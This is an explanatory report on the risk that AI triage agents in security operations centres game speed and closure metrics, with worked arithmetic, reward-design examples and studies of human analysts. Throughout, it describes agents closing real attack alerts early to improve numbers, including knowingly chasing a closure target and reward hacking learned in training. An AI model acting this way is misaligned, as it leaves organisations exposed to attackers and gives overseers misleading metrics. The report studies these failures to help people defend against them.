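# Metric gaming risks when AI agents triage security alerts

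## How security alerts are triaged and how the work is measured

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations staff their own, and others pay an outside firm. Much of the work begins with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. Someone must then decide whether to close the alert as harmless or escalate it to an analyst for closer investigation. This first decision is called triage. Closing an alert usually ends the investigation, so if the alert came from a real attack, the attacker carries on unwatched.

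Triage agents, which are language-model systems that gather evidence on an alert and then close or escalate it, now do part of this work. In a survey of 444 respondents, the security training organisation SANS (2026) found that 79% of SOCs use some kind of AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% have built these tools into a defined workflow. Managers and customers often judge SOCs on how fast they work and how much work they complete. An agent that closes alerts quickly improves these measures just as much when some of the alerts were about real attacks. This raises concerns about metric gaming, which is behaviour that improves a measured number without improving, or while harming, what the number stands for.

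### One alert, from rule to decision

Many organisations run an "impossible travel" rule, which flags cases such as an employee's account signing in from Manchester at 9:00 am and from Singapore at 9:40 am. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts* describes a version that fires when one user is active in two places within less time than the journey should take. The software first spends seven days learning a new user's habits. It ignores trips if the company has marked both internet addresses as safe, but the alert fires as normal if only one is marked safe.

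The alert then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and alerts from laptops, servers, network sensors and cloud services. Analysts usually do their triage there, according to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026). Most SOCs sort their analysts into three tiers, though no formal standard prescribes this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the usual division: tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for attackers that no alert has caught. A tier 1 analyst therefore picks the alert out of the queue and makes a decision that can end all scrutiny of it. This decision tends to fall to the least experienced analysts. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) puts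 tier 1 analysts at zero to two years of experience, working from documented playbooks.

The analyst mostly checks for an innocent explanation. The employee may be using a VPN, which routes traffic through another location. Or the employee may have flown to Singapore with a phone in airplane mode that stayed connected to the company's email service until it signed in from there after landing. Microsoft advises analysts to dismiss the alert once they have confirmed one of these explanations, and to suspend the account and reset the password if the location is unlikely for that user. A large download of files from the new location would be a strong sign of a break-in.

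### Why most alerts are harmless even when the rule worked

In the VPN case the rule worked as intended. The account did appear in two distant places, but the rule lacked the information that explained why. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 SOC practitioners, who distinguish two kinds of alert that outsiders lump together. A false alarm is an alert with no real security event behind it. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matched its pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation, such as a warning about a vulnerable version of Java that the company knowingly keeps because old systems need it. The practitioners attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers.

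Vendors do not always use these terms in the same way. Microsoft classifies the alerts about the traveller and the VPN user as "false positive", and reserves "benign true positive" for activity such as an authorised penetration test. A product's false-positive figure can therefore include alerts from rules that worked correctly as well as from rules that misfired.

Benign triggers are so common because people write detection rules broadly. A narrow rule misses attacks, while a broad one only gives analysts more alerts to check. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the nine-member SOC of a US supercomputing centre. The centre's network monitor alone produced 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, at 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack, at least 27% came from failed attack attempts, and 49%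 were benign triggers. Nine people cannot read that many alerts, and since 2020 a router has handled some of them automatically by blocking the addresses involved.

These figures come from one unusual site. Parts of its network are open to researchers all over the world, so strange connections are normal there. A bank would have a different mix of alerts, but attacks would have to be hundreds of times more common than they were here to make up even a few per cent of the total. That rarity matters for nearly every metric below.

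### What a triage agent does

SOCs had automation long before language models. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier systems run every alert through a fixed analysis, while an agent chooses its own searches, reads the results, and decides when it has seen enough.

Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* sets out the steps for one commercial product:

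1. The agent reads the alert and its metadata. By default it waits five minutes first, so that late events can arrive. If the alert looks low-risk at this point, the agent stops.
2. It gathers context. It looks up addresses, domains and files in threat-intelligence databases, checks when the organisation first and last saw them, and reconstructs which program started which.
3. It weighs what came back, looks for gaps, and plans further searches. It can go round this loop several times.
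4. It gives a verdict of true or false positive, with a confidence level, a written explanation and suggestions for what to check next.

An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The early stop in step 1 means that a wrong first impression ends the investigation before the agent has gathered any context.

Dropzone AI, which sells triage agents, has published a case similar to the Manchester and Singapore one. Its agent traced the suspicious addresses to the mobile carrier Verizon, reviewed 30 days of the user's earlier addresses, checked the state of the device and the login, and found meetings in Denver in the user's calendar. It closed the alert as a false positive within minutes, without human involvement. Dropzone chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often such reasoning is correct. But it does show a well-supported closure, because the agent found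 positive evidence of an innocent explanation instead of merely finding no evidence of an attack.

Google's agent, used by itself, only shows its verdict next to the alert, and an analyst decides what to do. Other agents close alerts without an analyst. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent marks alerts it judges to be false alarms as false positives and resolves them, but leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert malicious. As of May 2026, it handled phishing emails reported by users and, in preview, some identity and cloud alerts, but not yet unusual logins.

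A customer can turn an agent that only advises into one that closes alerts by adding a branch to a playbook, which is a scripted workflow. Google's *Agentic Automation* gives an example in which the branch follows the agent's verdict. A "false positive" verdict with high confidence goes straight to an action that closes the alert, while one with low or medium confidence goes to an analyst. The confidence score then determines which of these alerts are closed without an analyst, so the result depends on whether the agent is right when it is confident.

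### Measures of speed

The common time metrics are all averages of the gap between two timestamps:

$$\text{mean time} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_i^{\text{end}} - t_i^{\text{start}}\right)$$

They differ in which timestamps they use and in what the $n$ items are.

- Mean time to detect (MTTD) runs from the start of an incident to the moment someone identifies it.
- Mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) runs from the moment an alert fires to the moment a human begins working on it. Rootly's *Incident Response Metrics* defines both of these measures in this way.
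- Mean time to resolve (MTTR) runs from an alert's creation to its closure.

The abbreviations are used inconsistently. Microsoft uses MTTR for "mean time to resolve" in the documentation for Sentinel, its SIEM product. VMRay, another security vendor, takes the R to mean "respond" and measures up to the first meaningful action against the threat. SOC-CMM, a framework that many SOCs use to assess themselves, also uses "respond", which Casoria and colleagues define, for that framework, as the time from identifying an incident to handing it over to incident response. SOC-CMM uses the A in MTTA for "analyse" and has a separate "mean time to pick-up", which is close to acknowledgement. Corelight's *What is MTTR?* lists "recovery" as another meaning of the R.

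The average time to resolve includes every closed alert, harmless or not, whereas the average time to respond, as SOC-CMM defines it, includes only what somebody has identified as an incident. So if an agent wrongly closes an attack after ten seconds, that alert lowers the average time to resolve and is left out of the average time to respond.

### Measures of volume and accuracy

The closure rate is the number of alerts closed in a period divided by the number received. The autonomous closure rate counts only closures with no human involved.

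To measure accuracy, evaluators sort the agent's decisions into four counts. True positives (TP) are attack alerts that the agent escalated, and false negatives (FN) are attack alerts that it closed. False positives (FP) are harmless alerts that it escalated, and true negatives (TN) are harmless alerts that it closed. "False positive" here describes the agent's decision, while in the product documentation above it describes the alert itself. A harmless alert that the agent correctly closes is therefore a false positive in Microsoft's terms but a true negative in these counts.

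Suppose an agent receives 1,000 alerts in a day, 10 of them from attacks. It escalates 50, including 6 of the 10 from attacks, and closes the other 950. By evening, human analysts have closed 30 of the 50 escalated alerts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Closure rate | closed / received | 980 / 1,000 = 98% |
| Autonomous closure rate | closed with no human / received | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
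| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 6 / 50 = 12% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.20 |
| Missed-attack rate (false-negative rate) | FN / (TP + FN) | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Investigation load | (TP + FP) / all alerts | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Share of closures that were right (negative predictive value) | TN / (TN + FN) | 946 / 950 = 99.6% |

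Precision is the share of alerts reaching analysts that are worth their time. Recall is the share of attack alerts that reach analysts, and the missed-attack rate is the share that don't. The bottom row looks good even with a missed-attack rate of 40% because attacks are rare. Tsegai and colleagues, who use the same formulas, insist on reading investigation load together with the missed-attack rate, since a system that closed every alert would have a load of zero.

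The missed-attack rate covers only attacks that raised an alert, so even a perfect rate doesn't show that every attack was caught. Of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against their alert logs, four were undetectable from the network alerts, so no triage agent reading those alerts could have caught them.

### Who reads which number

Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* sorts SOC metrics by audience. Tactical metrics are for the SOC team, operational ones for the chief information security officer and their direct reports, and strategic ones for executives and the board. The metrics at each level roll up into those at the next.

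SOCs may score analysts individually. Microsoft's standard dashboard for its SIEM includes mean time to triage for each incident owner, and some SOCs judge analysts by tickets closed, as Alahmadi and colleagues note. Managers also watch averages for the whole team. Microsoft's *Manage your SOC better with incident metrics* recommends mean time to triage and mean time to resolve, among others. "Number of incidents handled" has been the top reported SOC metric for ten years running, according to the SANS survey as covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*.

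Customers of an outside SOC use these metrics to check whether it is meeting its service-level agreement, a contractual promise about availability or response. Time to acknowledge suits this purpose well, and VMRay recommends it. Such arrangements are common. Five of the seven SOCs in the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues served outside clients.

Triage agents come with their own metrics. The performance page for Microsoft's agent shows daily activity, mean time to triage and computing units consumed. A card above the incident queue counts "incidents addressed", which are incidents with alerts that the agent has classified as true or false positives, whether or not the classification was correct. Microsoft suggests using this data to highlight return on investment and to support decisions about extending automation.

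A SOC can calculate its speed and volume figures from ticket timestamps with little extra work. The missed-attack rate is harder to calculate because someone has to know which of the closed alerts were attacks, and alerts are closed so that nobody has to look at them again. Researchers avoid this problem by using recorded data in which the attacks are already known. A working SOC has to re-examine closed alerts, or plant simulated attacks and check whether they are missed.

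### Goodhart's law and three causes of early closure

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)*, Brigida (2025) writes that "anytime a metric becomes a target, it changes behavior", and recalls an analyst who had low closure numbers but was mentoring colleagues and handling the most incidents. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) warns that the wrong measures can waste time or encourage harmful practices, and advises SOCs to pair their metrics with quality checks.

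Metrics don't cause every bad closure, though. Early closure means closing an alert before the evidence justifies it, whatever the cause. If the Singapore login had instead come from a thief with the password, the agent could still have closed the alert for at least three different reasons.

The agent may have lacked skill or evidence. Perhaps it searched for the wrong user name, found nothing, and took that as a sign that the activity was harmless. Tsegai and colleagues saw this pattern in agents built on a general-purpose model with no special training for the task. When searches returned no records, four of their five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, which can be explained without assuming that a metric influenced the agents.

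Developers might have trained the agent with a score that went up for fast closures, or an operator might have put a closure target in its instructions. The agent then runs two searches instead of the six it would otherwise have run, or settles for "probably travelling" on less evidence. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so the agent need not have any notion of cheating. This still counts as metric gaming, which need not be deliberate.

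Or the agent may have knowingly pursued the target against the purpose of the task. It would have had the evidence, recognized that the login probably involved theft, and closed the alert because closures counted toward the target. This is a much stronger claim than the other two.

Whether an agent lacks skill, lacks evidence or is responding to its incentives, the visible result is the same closed ticket with an attacker still inside. Telling these causes apart requires experiments. If better searches and fuller logs eliminate the bad closures, the agent lacked skill or evidence. If the model, the alert and the available logs stay the same and only the reward or the stated target changes, any rise in bad closures comes from the incentive. Showing that the agent knew what it was doing requires further evidence, such as written reasoning in which it calls the alert a likely attack before closing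 it. Even that is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its decision.

The remedies also differ. Removing a closure target does not help an agent that cannot find the right log. Better logs might, but they may do little if the agent is rewarded for not reading them.

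## Why speed and closure targets can reward closing too early

An agent can game a metric only if some bad decisions improve it. Simple arithmetic shows how much a SOC's metrics can improve when alerts about real attacks are wrongly closed.

### What an average rewards

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day. Of these, 990 are harmless and take an analyst 30 minutes each to close, while 10 come from attacks and take 300 minutes each. The mean time to resolve (MTTR) is

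$$\frac{990 \times 30 + 10 \times 300}{1000} = 32.7 \text{ minutes}$$

The SOC then installs a triage agent that closes every harmless alert in one minute and escalates every attack. MTTR falls to 3.99 minutes. This is a real gain, because analysts no longer spend 495 hours a day on harmless alerts.

If the agent also closes 4 of the 10 attacks, again in one minute each, MTTR falls by another 30%, to 2.79 minutes. Of the 994 alerts it has closed, 990 (99.6%) were still closed correctly, but it has missed 40% of the attacks.

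Attacks are only 1% of the alerts, but they account for 75% of the total time once the harmless ones take a minute each. Wrongly closing one attack after a minute saves 299 minutes. To save that much on harmless alerts, the agent would have to handle all 990 of them about 18 seconds faster each. Closing that one attack cuts MTTR by 7.5%, compared with less than 1% before the SOC had the agent. So the faster the agent handles harmless alerts, the more MTTR improves when it wrongly closes an attack.

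Missed attacks affect other time metrics differently. The median time to resolve is one minute whether or not the agent misses the four attacks, so it neither rewards nor reveals the misses. The average time to respond can improve, because it covers only identified incidents. If the four missed attacks were hard ones that would have taken 450 minutes each, and the other six took 200 each, missing the four lowers the average from 300 minutes to 200.

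### The closing threshold

How sure should an agent be before it closes an alert? Let $p$ be the probability that the alert comes from an attack, $c$ the cost of a review by an analyst, and $M$ the cost of missing an attack. Assume for now that a review always catches the attack. Escalating then costs $c$, and closing costs $pM$ on average, so closing is cheaper only when

$$pM < c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{c}{M}$$

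The agent should close an alert only if the chance of an attack is below $c/M$, where $c$ is the cost of a review and $M$ is the cost of a missed attack. With invented costs of $25 for a review and $500,000 for a missed attack, the threshold is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

The figures are invented but plausible. Casoria and colleagues put the full cost of a tier 1 analyst at $59.40 an hour, so $25 buys about 25 minutes of work. They also cite an average US breach cost of $10.22 million. If one missed attack in twenty leads to a breach of that size, the expected loss per missed attack is about $500,000. The imbalance between the two costs matters more than the exact numbers, which is why *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes triage as cost-sensitive.

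Suppose the metric counts $c$ but leaves out $M$. Escalating then costs $25 and closing costs nothing, so closing scores better at every value of $p$, even if the agent is certain the alert is an attack. A small penalty for misses doesn't help much. If the score charges $500 for a missed attack, the threshold for escalating is 5%, a thousand times too high. The agent would then close an alert with a 4% chance of being an attack, which saves $25 at an expected cost of $20,000.

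Every rule for automatic closure contains a threshold, and so does every training reward that scores closures and escalations, though operators may never write it down. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests a pipeline in which a "benign" verdict closes the alert if the model's confidence is at least 0.7, or 0.9 under a stricter policy. If these were true probabilities, an alert closed at 0.7 would have a 30% chance of being an attack. If a review costs $25, closing that alert makes sense only if a missed attack costs less than about $83. But a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to the real probability, so someone would have to measure how often confident verdicts are wrong.

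The simple formula leaves out several factors that raise the sensible threshold. Analysts sometimes miss attacks too. If a review catches only half of them, it is worth half as much, and the threshold doubles to 1 in 10,000. One attack may also set off several alerts, so analysts may still catch the attack after one of them is closed.

The biggest complication is that analysts' time is limited. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about 1 alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. With the invented costs, an agent that knew only this rate should escalate every alert, which would send tens of thousands of alerts a day to nine people. When analysts are already busy, reviewing one alert means neglecting another, so a review really costs far more than the analyst's wage. The SOC then does better to rank alerts by probability and escalate as many as its analysts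 can handle, but their limited time doesn't justify setting $M$ to zero.

Leaving out $M$ also makes the business case for automation look stronger than it is. Casoria and colleagues set the rate of undetected errors to zero in their main simulations. When they add the $10.22 million breach cost, full automation with their most accurate type of model breaks even at about one breach from a missed alert every seven years. Their simulated SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, so that is one such miss in roughly 2.5 million alerts.

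### When to stop investigating

The threshold takes $p$ as given, but an agent can change $p$ by investigating further. At each step it must choose whether to close the alert, escalate it or run another query, so investigation is a stopping problem.

In the earlier example, an employee's account signs in from Manchester and then Singapore. Suppose that after a few searches the agent puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. This is above the threshold, so if the agent had to stop now, it should escalate, which costs $25. It could instead check whether the Singapore login came from the employee's own phone. Say this check gives the right answer 99% of the time.

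- If the phone matches, the chance of an attack drops to about 1 in 99,000 and the agent can close the alert. The remaining risk adds $5 to the expected cost.
- If it doesn't match, the agent escalates. This happens about 1.1% of the time and adds $0.27.

The check lowers the expected cost from $25 to $5.27, a saving of nearly $20. It might take a minute and a few cents of computing. But if the SOC judges the agent by how long it takes, the extra minute hurts its score and the saving doesn't improve it, so the agent scores best by running no queries.

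MTTR also affects whether the agent closes or escalates an alert when it stops investigating. Closing an alert ends its measured time immediately, while an escalated alert stays open until an analyst has finished with it. In the 1,000-alert example, a closed alert takes 1 minute and an escalated one takes 300.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general version of this, building on a 1991 model of employees by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. An agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, and its evaluation covers only some of them. It gives each aspect a weight:

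$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the aspect matters, $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\lambda$ is how much the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose speed and certainty matter equally ($w_i = 1$ for both), the evaluation rewards only speed ($r_i = 1$ for speed and 0 for certainty), and $\lambda$ is one half. Speed then gets a weight of 1 and certainty gets 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal split of effort is 50/50, but the agent puts 80% into speed and 20% into certainty.

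The proof gives the direction of the distortion but not its size, which depends heavily on $\lambda$. If a model has learned to prioritize catching attackers and barely responds to the time target, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the theorem still holds but has little practical importance. Only experiments can show how large $\lambda$ is for a given model.

Some published reward functions penalize investigation. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) is a training environment for agents that respond to incidents. Its reward deducts 0.1 for every step, adds 1 for each correct containment action, such as isolating a hijacked computer, and deducts 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap. It has no penalty for leaving the attack uncontained, which Barnes calls an intentional omission to be corrected at a later stage of training. Before the cap applies, and counting the deduction for the extra step, an agent that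 is less than 40% sure of the target will score better on average by leaving a suspected attack alone than by containing it.

Yet when Barnes tested four leading models of the time that had not been trained on this reward, they erred in the other direction, taking containment actions in 62.5% to 100% of episodes. Between 45% and 82.5% of episodes included at least one wrong action. GPT-5.2 first acted at about step 4 of 15. These models also stopped investigating too soon, but they went on to act instead of closing the alert. Cutting an investigation short leads to early closure only if something also favours closing, such as a timer that stops when the alert is closed.

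A reward can also encourage investigation. In *I2C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask useful questions about network alerts. At each point in a set of recorded investigations, larger models proposed next steps, and a separate panel of models ranked the findings those steps aimed for. The agent received a higher reward for questions aimed at higher-ranked findings and was not penalized for asking extra questions. On infiltration alerts, it reached an F1 score of 0.731 after a full investigation, against 0.515 when it had to decide from the initial evidence alone. This comparison is better evidence for the value of investigation than for the value of the reward. Because the reward credits questions without running them, an agent could also learn to ask questions that sound important but that no log can answer.

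### Why the errors stay out of the data

People rarely look at a closed alert again, so the SOC mostly learns the truth about the alerts that the agent escalated. This may make it hard to notice and correct the agent's mistakes in the alerts it closed.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name. Its example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the same problem in lending. Repayment records showed whether an AI system was right to reject people whom loan officers had approved, but people the officers had rejected and the system approved had no records because they never got a loan. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective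 Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients receive the definitive test.

Analysts learn whether an alert was an attack only if the agent escalates it. The agent that missed 4 of 10 attacks escalated six alerts, and analysts confirmed all six as attacks. The SOC's records therefore show six attacks, all caught, for an apparent missed-attack rate of zero. But those records barely narrow down the real rate, because anywhere from none to all of the 994 closed alerts could have been attacks. Recall could be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%.

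These records then become training data. *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier triage systems that learn from analysts' past decisions, including AACT, which imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically. If a SOC retrains its agent on the closures above, 4 of the 10 attacks will be labelled as harmless activity, and the new version may close similar attacks with more confidence. If evaluators use the same records to score a new product on a replay of old alerts, they will count a false positive each time it correctly escalates one of those four attacks.

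Everyday feedback also favors closing alerts, because analysts notice needless escalations and complain about them, but no one complains about a wrong closure unless the attack is discovered some other way. A team that tunes its agent in response to complaints will keep adjusting it to close more alerts.

Triage decisions are easier to check than bail decisions. The logs behind a closed alert usually survive for a while, so a SOC can investigate a sample of closed alerts if it is willing to pay for the analysts' time, whereas nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

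### Four ways a measure fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a target can spoil a measure, which the law's usual wording doesn't explain. Triage has examples of all four.

The **regressional** Goodhart effect occurs because an imperfect measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for noise. A manager who tries twenty agents and keeps the one with the lowest MTTR may get a good agent, but is also likely to get one that had easier alerts that month or closed some alerts that were real attacks. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure.

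In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds in the normal range can break down at the extremes. Among analysts who take 20 to 40 minutes per alert, the faster ones may well be more skilled. But once an agent is down to one minute per alert, skipping checks may be the easiest way left to save time.

In the **causal** form, someone changes the number without changing what it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores. A SOC could similarly use a playbook to close every alert still open after an hour, which would cap MTTR without catching any attackers.

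Metric gaming is adversarial when other parties respond to the measure for their own ends. In a well-known story that may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A SOC that rewards closures might similarly end up with noisier detection rules, since harmless alerts are easy to close. Training an agent on a closure reward is also adversarial in this sense, because the reward shifts what the agent pursues towards the metric. Attackers can respond to the measure too. An attacker who knows that a SOC quickly closes travel alerts can wait until an employee is abroad.

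Regressional failure requires no agent that responds to the metric at all.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising a measure is merely useless or actively harmful depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough (a "long tail"), heavy optimisation can damage the goal. The paper did not study SOCs, but triage looks like a bad case because the gap between time saved and real value is a few dollars for most closures and could be millions for a few.

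### How a metric reaches an agent

An agent sees the SOC manager's dashboard only if someone gives it access, so speed and closure targets influence its decisions mainly through training rewards, written instructions, and managers' choices between products or settings.

The reward in OpenSec is an example of the training route, through which designers' preferences also enter. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (Sahay, Eapen and colleagues, 2026) lists six requirements for its system, which uses reinforcement learning to sort network traffic before a language model examines it. The first is to minimise false alarms, and none of the six mentions missed attacks, although the system's reward does penalise them. Behaviour learned in training can persist after deployment, even if the operator's instructions never mention speed.

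Instructions work faster, because an operator can write "resolve alerts within two minutes" or "close at least 95% of alerts without escalation" into the agent's prompt, and its behaviour may change the same day. A fixed closure quota does the most damage during an intrusion, when the SOC most needs its analysts. On the day with 990 harmless alerts, an agent can close 95% of the 1,000 alerts without closing any about an attack. If an intruder sets off 100 of that day's 1,000 alerts, only 900 are harmless, so the agent has to close at least 50 alerts about the intrusion to reach 950.

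Managers compare products or settings and keep whichever gives the best figures, which can favour early closing even if nobody rewards the agent for it or tells it to close quickly. ServiceNow's *Security Operations Efficiency dashboard*, for example, shows closed incidents per analyst and average resolution time. Vendors advertise similar numbers. Ontinue's *Security Theatre*, an article that criticises "busy metrics", also reports that the company's automation resolved 97% of customer incidents in 2025. That automation follows fixed rules, and the percentage counts the incidents it resolved, whether or not the resolution was correct.

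Here is how the two agents from the 1,000-alert example would compare:

| | Escalates all 10 attacks | Closes 4 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MTTR | 3.99 minutes | 2.79 minutes |
| Autonomous closure rate | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Investigation load | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Missed-attack rate | 0% | 40% |

A manager who sees only the first four rows will choose the worse agent. The last row would change the decision, but the SOC usually can't fill it in.

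Selection is also harder to detect by experiment. Researchers can identify an agent that responds to its instructions by changing only the stated target, but an agent selected for its good metrics might behave the same under every target. Such an agent closes alerts about real attacks because it is bad at triage, and the SOC keeps using it because the metric makes it look good. To detect the selection effect, researchers would have to compare the agents that SOCs keep with the ones they reject.

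### When speed is worth having

SOCs have good reason to measure speed, because attackers move quickly. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to spread beyond the first machine (the "breakout time"), according to Casoria and colleagues. An alert that sits in a queue for a day may be useless even if an analyst eventually reads it correctly, and the 2023 breach at the outsourcing company Capita grew while an alert waited. In the 1,000-alert example, clearing the harmless alerts frees analysts to reach the attacks in time.

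A slow agent can be as dangerous as a careless one, but delay matters mainly when there is an attack, so its expected cost depends on $p$, the probability of an attack. Suppose each minute an attacker goes unnoticed costs $5,000, another invented figure. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack, one more minute of checking costs $5 on average, and the phone check was worth nearly $20, so the agent should still run it. At a 20% chance, the minute costs $1,000 on average, and the agent should escalate immediately. A good agent is therefore quick to escalate and slower to close. MTTR rewards nearly the opposite, because the clock stops when the agent closes an alert but keeps running when it escalates one.

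A speed target does little harm if the agent can meet it without gathering less evidence. A ten-minute limit makes no difference to an agent that finishes all its checks in two. Tighter limits can also work if the SOC specifies which checks must happen before closure, so the agent can save time only through faster searches, parallel searches or shorter queues. Stopping the clock when the agent either closes or escalates an alert also helps, because it removes the advantage of closing over escalating, though the agent can still save time by investigating less. Targets for the first response have a similar weakness. The consultancy WWT notes that if analysts have 15 minutes to "respond", alerts will get an owner quickly, but the investigation may start later.

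If the agent can save time by checking less, the SOC also needs to measure missed attacks. WWT suggests considering time to detect alongside the attacks that staff missed in a simulated break-in. The SOC's scorecard also has to penalize misses heavily enough. If a review costs $25 and a missed attack costs $500,000, a miss should count as much as 20,000 unnecessary reviews. A scorecard that weights speed and accuracy equally may penalize misses far too little.

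## What studies of human analysts show about ticket metrics and alert fatigue

Managers measured SOC analysts by ticket counts and closure times long before triage agents arrived, and many people in the field are sure that these metrics make analysts close alerts too early. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in an April 2026 blog post that measuring the number of tickets processed or the time taken to close one gives staff a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them. Infosecurity Magazine summarized his conclusion in the headline *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*.

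### The case against counting tickets

Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* points out that IT service desks use the same ticket metrics. But service desks have a natural check, because the owner of a broken laptop complains if someone closes the ticket without fixing it. Palo Alto Networks' *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* (2020) draws a similar contrast with network operations centres, the teams that keep networks running. Mean time to resolution suits those teams because their aim is uptime, but it can do harm in a SOC. A network outage stays visible until someone fixes it, while an attack can continue unnoticed after an analyst closes the ticket.

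Chismon also objects to counting detection rules, because analysts will write as many as they can, including poor ones that produce more false positives. This makes the ticket metrics less reliable, since alerts from poor rules are often the quickest to close. A SOC that counts both rules and tickets could see both numbers rise every month without catching any more attackers.

Chismon would judge a SOC by whether it detects and responds to attacks in time. This is hard to measure from real attacks because few should get past an organisation's other defences, and an attack that nobody detects has no detection time to include in the average. He therefore recommends simulated attacks, some covert ("red teaming") and others run openly with the defenders ("purple teaming"). Purple teaming can cover more attack paths because nobody spends time hiding. He would still let a SOC manager track ticket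 numbers to monitor the team's week-by-week health, as long as the manager doesn't report them outside the SOC, or arguably even to the analysts.

This argument about incentives is sensible, but it doesn't show how often analysts act on them. The same is true of similar warnings from companies that sell SOC services. CyberCX, for example, suggests that measuring mean time to triage may encourage the shortest possible investigation, and that analysts judged only on accuracy may spend too long making sure that every detail fits.

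### What fieldwork and interviews found

Sundaramurthy and colleagues used anthropological methods to study analysts in three SOCs, all in educational institutions. *How do information security workers use host data?* (Bridges, Jannacone and colleagues, 2018) summarises the fieldwork, in which the researchers shadowed analysts and took jobs in the SOCs. They found conflicts built into the job. Analysts said that constant learning motivated them, but they also faced continual pressure to prove their worth to management through metrics and reports. The fieldwork produced a model of burnout in which managers' assessments of performance play a part.

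Alahmadi and colleagues rely on this fieldwork for their claim that some SOCs judge analysts by the tickets they close and that the pressure leads to fatigue and burnout. They also say that the pressure leads to human error, but the study they cite for this asked system operators what they thought caused security misconfigurations. It does not show that a closure target makes an analyst close an alert about a real attack.

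Their own study added a survey of 20 practitioners to the 21 interviews. The interviews were mainly about alert quality, and the pressure participants described was often to escalate. Staff at firms that monitor other companies' networks said that analysts raise every suspicious alarm with the customer to avoid looking incompetent or risking a fine. One engineer said that most analysts "are afraid not to raise them to the customer".

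This fits the general idea that incentives shape triage, but it also shows that the direction of the effect depends on which error is punished. An analyst who must close forty tickets a day has a reason to close the doubtful ones, while an outside firm that is penalized for missed attacks has a reason to pass them on. Both pressures can exist in the same SOC if the contract penalizes missed attacks and the team's dashboard tracks closed tickets. Chismon describes analysts in this position, whose managers measure how fast they click "false positive" and then shame them when they miss a real attack.

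The way researchers recruit and interview analysts probably hides some of the problem. Alahmadi and colleagues note that taking part in a study is a burden for analysts whose managers assess them on how many tickets they close each day, so the analysts under the most pressure may be the least likely to volunteer. Senior managers distributed the survey and helped arrange the interviews, and one SOC had several staff interviewed together. Few analysts would admit under those conditions that they close tickets unread.

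The other interviews covered metrics less. Bridges and colleagues asked 13 staff in five organisations 25 questions about their role, the data they collect from computers, and their tools. The interviews convinced them that operators are extremely busy, which makes hurried triage plausible, but they didn't set out to study how managers score analysts.

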